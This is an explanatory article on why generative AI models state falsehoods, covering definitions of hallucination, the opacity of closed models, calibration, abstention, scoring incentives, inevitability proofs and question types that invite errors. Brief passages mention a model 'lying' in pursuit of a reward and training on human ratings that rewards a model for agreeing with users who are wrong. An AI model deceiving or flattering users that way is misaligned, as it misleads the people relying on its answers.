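# Errors of AI systems that users cannot inspect: how to anticipate them, how to check for them and who is responsible

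## What is a hallucination, and what can the user of a closed model not see?

Generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, although they disagree about which ones count. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", finished at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The Chinese model DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. None of the three titles is right, and Kalai's dissertation dates from 2001.

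In each answer, the topic suits a computer scientist and the university exists, so a reader who saw only one answer would find nothing in the text to doubt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models did no better on a different question. Asked in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each invented a different answer, one of which was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth".

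Most people who get such answers are using closed models, which means they cannot examine the model's training data or the computation that produced the answer.

### How a model produces an answer

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, the philosopher Rathkopf (2026) defines a generative model as a machine learning system that produces complex outputs by sampling from a distribution learned from training data, and that goes beyond the exact examples in those data. For a language model, this distribution gives the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

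The developer gathers a very large body of text, the training data, and has the model predict each next word in it. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to give a higher probability to the words that actually came next. DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 600 billion weights. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. When training ends, the developer has the final weights. The model can reproduce some passages of its training text but has no library of documents to look things up in.

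To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Two settings control the draw, as Šekrst (2026) explains in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* The first is temperature, and raising it gives unlikely words a better chance. A temperature of T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. The second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely words. At a top-p of 0.8, the program draws only from the fewest candidates whose probabilities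 add up to at least 80%, which here are the first two.

Because of this element of chance, the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The loop of computing and drawing has no step that checks the growing sentence against the facts. Some chatbots search the web first and add what they find to the input, which gives the model better material but doesn't change the loop.

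### False compared with what?

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what it is compared with. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how this standard has changed. In machine translation, the word meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage of a summary that the source document did not support, even a true one. They also distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that cannot be verified from it. If an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, the addition is extrinsic and may well be true.

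When people began to question models without supplying a document, answers had to be compared with the world instead of a source, and the meaning of "extrinsic" changed. Kalai and colleagues use it for hallucinations that conflict with the training data or with reality, as does Cossio (2025) in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. The invented dissertations are extrinsic in this sense. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. To show one, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 every time, although the question contained the word, which has one D.

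The two yardsticks can give opposite verdicts on the same sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (how much of that world the model was given) and a rule for conflicts between sources. An answer is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under that specification. This doesn't settle which yardstick is best. It does mean that customers can learn very little from a provider's claim of 40% fewer hallucinations unless the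 provider names the reference it used.

Some researchers define hallucination relative to the training data instead. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), a model hallucinates if it generates a claim that its training data do not support. This definition suits the paper's experiments on how well a model learns new facts. Taken literally in everyday use, it gives odd results, because a true conclusion counts as a hallucination if no training document contained it, while a myth that the model copied from a web page does not.

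For a related reason, Rathkopf rejects defining hallucination as departure from the training data. Scientists use generative models in the hope of finding something the data did not already contain, and this definition would count their discoveries as hallucinations. He sets three conditions instead. First, the output must misrepresent its target under the usual way of reading outputs of that kind. A generated picture of a cat that never lived meets this condition, even if the viewer knows the cat is not real, because people ordinarily read photographs as pictures of particular animals. Second, the misrepresentation must be non-strategic, meaning that it is an accident of generation and not a deliberate simplification like those scientists build into their models. Third, the model's own generative activity must have introduced the misrepresentation, so errors that came from the training data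 or the user's input do not count.

Rathkopf wrote this definition for science, but it also fits chatbots fairly well. A reader takes "Kalai's dissertation is entitled …" as a statement of fact, nobody intended the mistake, and as far as anyone can tell, the model composed the title itself. The same title in a short story the user requested would fail the first condition.

Rathkopf's conditions leave out how confident the answer sounds, which others treat as essential. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as cases in which a model confidently generates an untrue answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) strictly requires confidence, and counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. A wrong answer that begins "I am not sure, but maybe" is therefore not a hallucination, because the hedge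 gives the reader a cue to check. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that research should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

Rathkopf's third condition matters most for questions of blame because it separates what the model made up from what somebody put into it. It is also the condition that a user of a closed model is least able to check.

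### Copied, outdated and deceptive answers

If a model repeats a conspiracy website's claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, its answer is as wrong as the invented dissertations, but the model copied the falsehood rather than making it up.

An outdated answer is harder to classify. If the training data end in March and a company replaces its chief executive in April, the model will still name the old one. The data were right at the time and the model reproduced them faithfully, so on Rathkopf's account the error probably came from the data. Kim and colleagues, however, list missing recent information among the causes of genuine hallucination.

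Deception involves a purpose, either that of a person who instructs a chatbot to mislead customers or, more controversially, that of the system itself. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes arbitrary errors from cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward and from misconceptions it learned from bad data. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also count flattery, oversimplification and poorer replies to badly spelled questions as hallucinations, which stretches the word to cover nearly everything that can go wrong with an answer.

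*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) separated copied errors from invented ones by searching training text for the origin of false statements from a range of models. In a Type A error, the data contained the correct fact and the model still got it wrong. In a Type B error, the data contained the falsehood, or something true that misleads out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither. Type B corresponds only roughly to copying, because it includes errors that come from true text. For example, some of the non-existent software packages in models' import instructions were names of components inside somebody's own project, correct there and useless elsewhere. The training text was not false in these cases, but the model had not made up the name either.

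The procedure requires the training data. Of the eight models whose package names Ravichander and colleagues traced, only OLMo had publicly disclosed training data. For GPT-4, they instead searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found 13 of 25 false names there. This search establishes little about where any single name came from, because GPT-4 may have made up a matching name independently, and a name missing from OpenWebText may be in GPT-4's actual training data.

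An ordinary user has less evidence than that. Someone who doubts one of the Kalai titles can check it, for instance in a university library's catalogue, but can't learn there whether the model copied the title from a web page that credited it to Kalai or made it up. Finding the same false title through a web search would suggest copying, but the page might be newer than the model or written by a chatbot. The source of the error doesn't affect whether the user should rely on the answer, but it matters for deciding who was at fault. A copied error points towards the choice of training data and an invented one towards the way the developer built and trained the model, and the user has no evidence about either.

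Contradictions with the input are easier to catch if the user wrote the input. But a deployer, a business that uses a provider's model in its own service, may add instructions and documents that the user does not see. For example, a bank's customer cannot compare the chatbot's answer with a policy document that only the chatbot received.

### The dispute over the word

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the metaphor of hallucination. According to the summary in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024), they argue that the term implies that the model perceives something. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that this word is more considerate of people with mental disorders, but concedes that both terms come from psychiatry and humanise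 the machine. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, patients and models behave alike in filling gaps with something coherent, but they do so by quite different mechanisms.

Researchers who did adopt "confabulation" have given it nearly opposite meanings, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. When a model gets a question wrong, Kim and colleagues classify the error by asking the question again in about ten other phrasings that add no hints. If the model answers any of them correctly, the error is a "semantic illusion", named after people's tendency to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. If the model gets every phrasing wrong and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation, though this label is provisional because another phrasing might still succeed. In *Detecting hallucinations in large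 language models using semantic entropy*, by contrast, a confabulation is an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate it. The paper's example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues' test would class that error as a semantic illusion, because the model did sometimes answer correctly.

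Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 for a blunter term, "bullshit". Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* explains the term's background in Harry Frankfurt's philosophy. Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, from a bullshitter, who pretends to be trying to tell the truth but does not care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues hold that a language model cannot care either. The comparison partly fits how the sampling loop works, but Frankfurt's bullshitter intends to deceive people about what he is doing, and a program fits the description only if one drops that intent. More importantly for users, bullshit need not be false, so the label applies to a model's correct answers as much as to its wrong ones and does not help users identify the misleading ones.

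Rathkopf agrees that "hallucination" invites a false comparison with perception, and keeps it anyway, because the word has become too entrenched to replace.

### Levels of access and kinds of opacity

How much an outsider can learn about an error depends on the access allowed by the provider, the company that develops the model. People using a chat window have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access means full access to the model's weights and its internal activity while it processes an input.

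These levels of access determine which tests a person can run. The rephrasing test needs only black-box access. But when Kim and colleagues compared existing detection methods, signals from inside the model were more informative about confabulations than signals in the output, and a person using a chat window cannot access those internal signals.

Meta published the weights of the Llama models that Ravichander and colleagues tested, which gives anyone white-box access, but it did not publish the training data. A researcher can therefore examine the whole model and still be unable to tell whether it copied a particular mistake from that data.

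A system may be opaque for reasons other than secrecy. In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, defined a process as opaque to a particular person if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for judging its results. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in machine learning: a company may keep its system secret, a person may lack the skills to read code, or the system may work at such a scale, and so unlike human reasoning, that even experts cannot follow it. In 2020, Kathleen Creel distinguished three things a person might not know: the algorithm, how the code carries it out, and what happened on one particular run, which is usually what someone harmed by a false answer wants to know.

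Publishing a model removes the secrecy around it but does not make it less complex. Rathkopf, drawing on Humphreys and Creel, explains that the parameters in a traditional scientific model relate to properties of the thing under study, so a modeller who finds a wrong output can often trace it to one parameter and correct it there. In a deep neural network, it is unclear whether a single parameter represents anything at all, and an error cannot be traced to any one of them. The term "black box" can refer to either secrecy or complexity, which obscures the difference between them. Šekrst uses it for complexity, and notes that despite progress in explaining how models produce outputs, researchers still do not clearly understand why specific hallucinations emerge. In that sense, a model is a black box even to its developer, who has white-box access to it.

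A provider may be telling the truth when it says it does not know why its model gave a particular false answer. But the provider is far better placed than the user to search the training data for the falsehood and to rerun the question while recording the model's internal computations.

### Calibration and abstention

Users who cannot inspect a model would still benefit if it signalled how likely each answer was to be right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated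 but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

In a language model, the idea can apply both to the probabilities the model computes and to the confidence its wording conveys. A chat user sees only the wording, and a phrase such as "PGGB most commonly stands for" sounds equally sure whatever probabilities the model computed.

Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". When it is the better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a mistake loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right; if it loses nine, the threshold is 90%. Kalai and colleagues point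 out that an invented acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for a lift, so no single threshold suits every question.

OpenAI published figures that show how abstaining can make a model's answers more reliable. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. When the newer model gave a definite answer, it was right nearly half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for o4-mini. The older model still scores slightly higher on the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly. Many of the questions are obscure (one asks in which years Santa Anna was vice president), so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

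## Why do generative models produce false statements, and can this be stopped?

A model that learns only to imitate text will usually produce some falsehoods, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for this in 2025. It applies to base models, which have been trained to predict the next word but have not gone through the later stages that turn them into chatbots. The argument compares producing a true statement with judging whether a finished statement is true, which looks easier. Kalai and colleagues showed that a base model must produce false statements roughly twice as often as it misjudges whether statements are true.

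### Judging statements and producing them

In the judging task, Is-It-Valid, a classifier has to label texts as valid or as errors. The set of all plausible texts divides into valid texts, V, and errors, E. If the texts are answers to a question about somebody's birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are valid, and every other date is an error. Half of the test texts are valid and come from the same source as the training data, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. The share of texts that the classifier labels wrongly is err_iiv, which would be 1/2 if it tossed a coin.

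A language model can serve as the classifier because it gives every text a probability. Kalai and colleagues label a text as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. Their theorem connects the result to err, the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than to be right, so |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It considers all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and is the gap between how often the model generates one of these texts and how often one turns up in the source of the training data.

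The proof covers the two ways the classifier can go wrong. It may accept an error, which means the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error comes up in the test with probability only 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier may also reject valid texts. If these make up a share q of the training source, they add q/2 to err_iiv. The model must then generate texts from below the threshold at a rate of at least q − δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this rate, because there are only |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so the rest must come from errors.

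Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a person whom the training data never mention and, to keep the numbers simple, must name a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and err_iiv is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

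The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training makes it small. Developers train base models to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that is larger when the model gives a lower probability to the text that came next. If δ were not zero, training could lower the penalty by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some common factor and rescaling the total to 100%. δ is therefore zero once training reaches a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

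### Facts that appear once

Judging whether a statement is correct is easy when the training data contain a pattern, as with spelling and grammar. It is hard for facts like a stranger's birthday, which a model cannot work out from the rest of its training text. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data.

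Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 do not contain that birthday. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. A calibrated base model still produces dates for these people as often as the source does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. We should therefore expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

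The model makes its errors on birthdays that are missing from its training data. The birthdays that appear once serve only to indicate how many are missing. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its data, including those that appear once, but still errs at close to the singleton rate.

The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate: δ, 2/364 for the number of dates, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for sampling error, where N is the number of training examples. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and below 8% with a million.

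A lower bound on the error rate does not predict the actual rate. National capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is almost zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, for example on personal web pages and publication servers, and models are notorious for inventing references. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from how the model stores information, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

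### Errors despite having the facts

Other errors are not caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK although the word was in the question. The model probably miscounted because it receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

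A model can also have the relevant fact and fail to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the person needs to bring the car. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which short distances appear with walking far more often than car washes appear in choices between walking and driving.

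Hu and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a person in terms that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. Models from four developers often chose the wrong scientist, in many cases after correctly answering a separate question about the decisive fact. Hu and colleagues also prove that the more frequent association determines the answer, but they assume that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations. This assumption is close to assuming the result, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

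### Why later training leaves errors in place

After the first stage of training, developers train models further, partly to reduce falsehoods, and this has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent answers because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score, however unsure the model is. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero.

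"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten prominent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so "I don't know" may score lower than a reply with false statements. Letting a model search the web does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

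In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how a method that reduces errors scores when only accuracy counts. Four leading models answered each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but accuracy also fell because some of the withheld answers were right. Grok 4's accuracy dropped from 49% to 36% and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. When a point was deducted for each wrong answer, the same method raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.21 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

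A laboratory that chose its methods by accuracy alone would therefore reject this one, but the experiment does not show that any laboratory has done so. Public leaderboards also do not prevent a developer from penalising wrong answers in its own training. Three of the argument's four authors worked at OpenAI when they published it in 2025, and OpenAI was free to do this on its own.

Scoring is probably not the only cause of false statements. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) points to training on human ratings, which rewards a model for agreeing with users even when they are wrong, because raters prefer replies that agree with them.

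### Penalties for wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns none, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when the model's probability of being right is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
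|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

An answer that is 80% likely to be right is thus worth giving at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 but not at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

The SAT, an American college admission test, once penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often scores well when the penalty is small but falls behind one that declines to answer more often when it is large. A model that adjusts to a stated penalty can do well in both cases. They also want the main benchmarks, including programming tests, to adopt the rule, because separate hallucination tests attract little attention. They acknowledge that users rarely specify how confident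 a model should be before it answers, so good behaviour on such a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

Evaluators can also penalize wrong answers without disclosing the penalty to the system being tested. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for products that retrieve documents before answering. It deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. Withholding the penalty lets the test measure how cautious a product is as sold.

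### Whether models respond, and what laboratories have changed

When Kalai and colleagues stated the rule to the four leading models, the models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not nearly enough. Unless they used the method of comparing two answers, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but they fell by 0.8 percentage points. Moon then told the models how likely a proposed answer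 was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. Abstention depended on the wording of the instruction and very little on the threshold, so a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing its chances of being right.

Training can change how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Teaching a model to follow whatever threshold it is given has proved harder. Moon trained one 7-billion-weight model to do this, but it behaved inconsistently at thresholds it had not been trained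 on. Moon also cites earlier research in which models learned to always abstain.

Laboratories have changed some of their practices since 2025. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that deducts a point for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without attaching numbers to the ranking. However, laboratories still report accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, which used accuracy as a headline figure for SimpleQA, contrary to the intentions of the test's designers.

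The effect of these changes is hard to isolate. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini makes far fewer mistakes on SimpleQA than o4-mini, mainly because it abstains much more often. Rewarding abstention should have this effect, but the two models differ in other ways too. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have decreased substantially since early models, but they don't separate the effect of scoring from that of better models and other training methods.

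### How image models invent things

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains, whereas language models build their output piece by piece. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real pictures and having the model learn to reverse the process. The model learns an approximation of the score function, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. At each step, this function gives the direction of change that would most quickly make the picture resemble the training data.

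Rathkopf describes a 2025 study by Aithal and colleagues that traces hallucinations to errors in this approximation. If the training pictures of hands form two separate clusters, one with the thumb on the left and one with the thumb on the right, the true direction switches abruptly halfway between them. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so the learned direction changes gradually and the push towards either cluster is weak in the middle. A picture passing through the middle can end up there and show a hand with two thumbs, although the training data contained no such hand.

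Aithal and colleagues also found a way to catch many of these outputs. At every step, the model predicts the finished picture, and this prediction fluctuates more from step to step when the result will fall between clusters. Discarding the outputs with the largest fluctuations removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept the vast majority of the good outputs. However, they worked with small models and artificial data whose true distribution they knew. They also counted every output from a sparse region of the data as a hallucination, the kind of definition that Rathkopf rejects.

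Rathkopf thinks hallucination is unavoidable for generators of this kind because no training set can determine which regions of a very large space contain real possibilities, so a model that goes beyond its data will sometimes be wrong. A chain of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, has produced detailed structures where none exist. The argument is plausible but not a proof, because the laws of chemistry might narrow the possibilities enough for a model to learn them. Researchers have to find out case by case how much these laws narrow them.

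### Is hallucination inevitable?

For language models, several researchers have offered proofs of inevitability. In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published one under the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set out its assumptions. There is a finite set of possible statements, of which at most K are facts, and K is tiny compared with the whole set. The model learns from n true statements. Given these, every statement outside the training data is equally likely to be a fact. If U is the set of statements outside the data, then with a probability of at least 1 − η:

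hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − K(n + 1)/(η|U|)

The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the true source is not in the training data, which was about 20% in the birthday example. A well-calibrated model must therefore hallucinate at about that rate. The last term grows with the size of the training set, n, so the bound becomes uninformative when n is very large, unless we also assume something about how often unseen statements occur.

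This leaves open whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava show that, under the same main assumptions, giving up calibration is not enough if the model innovates, meaning that it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. At most K of the |U| unseen statements are facts, and all are equally likely to be, so the chance that any given one is true is at most K/|U|. A model that innovates therefore has some probability of producing a falsehood, except in at most a fraction K/|U| of cases.

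The same framework also gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate. With a probability of at least 1 − η, this rate is at least the innovation rate (the share of output that consists of statements not in the training data) multiplied by 1 − K/(η|U|), where U is the set of unseen statements and K is the maximum number of them that could be true. Suppose one unseen statement in a thousand could be true and η is 1%. If 30% of a model's output consists of unseen statements, then with at least 99% probability at least 27% of its output is false. More training data do not help if the innovation rate stays the same. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination completely only by never going beyond its training data.

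The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for facts that follow from other facts. If the data include the statements that Anna is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Carla, then "Anna is older than Carla" is far more likely to be true than the reverse, even if the data never compare Anna and Carla directly. Das and Srivastava can relax the assumption somewhat, but the bounds then become weaker.

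Their experiment supports the theorem only modestly. They trained very simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and language models judge whether each output could be a review. The more the models innovated, the more of their outputs failed this test, but the judges were not checking facts. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relation holds for modern language models, and suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

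The proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, does not depend on calibration or on rare facts. As Müller and colleagues summarise it, the proof treats both the model and the truth as computable functions, meaning that a computer program could work out their outputs. A hallucination is any mismatch between the two, and every language model must produce a mismatch on at least one input. A single mismatch is enough to satisfy this result, so it implies nothing about how often a model errs on the questions people ask.

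Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. They accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. Their 2025 paper describes a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions stored in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

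Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not apply to this system because the system is miscalibrated, meaning that its replies occur with different frequencies than in human writing. It answers "I don't know" far more often than that reply appears in its training data. This kind of miscalibration need not mislead anyone, since such a model can still be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

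Das and Srivastava's theorem does not apply to the database either, because the database only repeats what it contains. The calculator does produce new statements, but arithmetic determines which are true, so the assumption that they are all equally likely fails. Xu and colleagues' theorem still applies to the system, because they count "I don't know" as a hallucination when the question has a true answer. It is not a hallucination in the usual sense of a falsehood that the model invented.

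A system that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise abstains, is useless for most of what people ask of a chatbot. A more useful model would have to answer questions outside any fixed list and decline only those it would get wrong, so it would need some way to tell which those are. Language models have partial internal signals of their own uncertainty, but the less reliable these signals are, the more correct answers a model must withhold to avoid a given number of false ones.

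## When should a user expect an error?

Some kinds of question get far more false answers than others. Users of a closed model can therefore judge from their question how likely an error is, even though they cannot see how uncertain the model is about its answer.

### Requests that tend to go wrong

The best-documented warning sign is a question about an obscure fact. Models do worse on facts that rarely appear in their training data. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured this effect in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. For each question in a trivia test, they counted the relevant documents in BLOOM's training text. BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of the questions with roughly ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with roughly 10,000.

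Nobody outside the provider can make that count for a closed model, but users usually have some idea of how much people have written about a subject. The fact itself has to be well covered, not just the subject. Santa Anna is one of the best-known figures in Mexican history, but few people write about his years as vice president, which is partly why the SimpleQA question about them is hard.

Models that do not search the web are prone to errors about recent events. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If someone asks it in December about an autumn election, it has to search, abstain or guess. Its knowledge of the last few months before the cutoff is probably weak too, because most of the text about those months did not exist yet. In 2023, Tu Vu and colleagues tested models on questions whose answers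 change at different speeds. Models of every size struggled with the fast-changing ones, so choosing a larger model did not solve the problem.

A question can also contain a false assumption. Someone who asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity is mistaken, since the committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect. A model may correct the assumption, or it may fluently explain something that never happened. Vu and colleagues found that models of every size also struggled with false premises. Xinyan Yu and colleagues found false assumptions in 25% of the questions they collected from online forums. This warning sign is hard to use because people who knew the premise was false would not have asked the question. Neutral wording helps because it assumes much less, as in "What did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for?"

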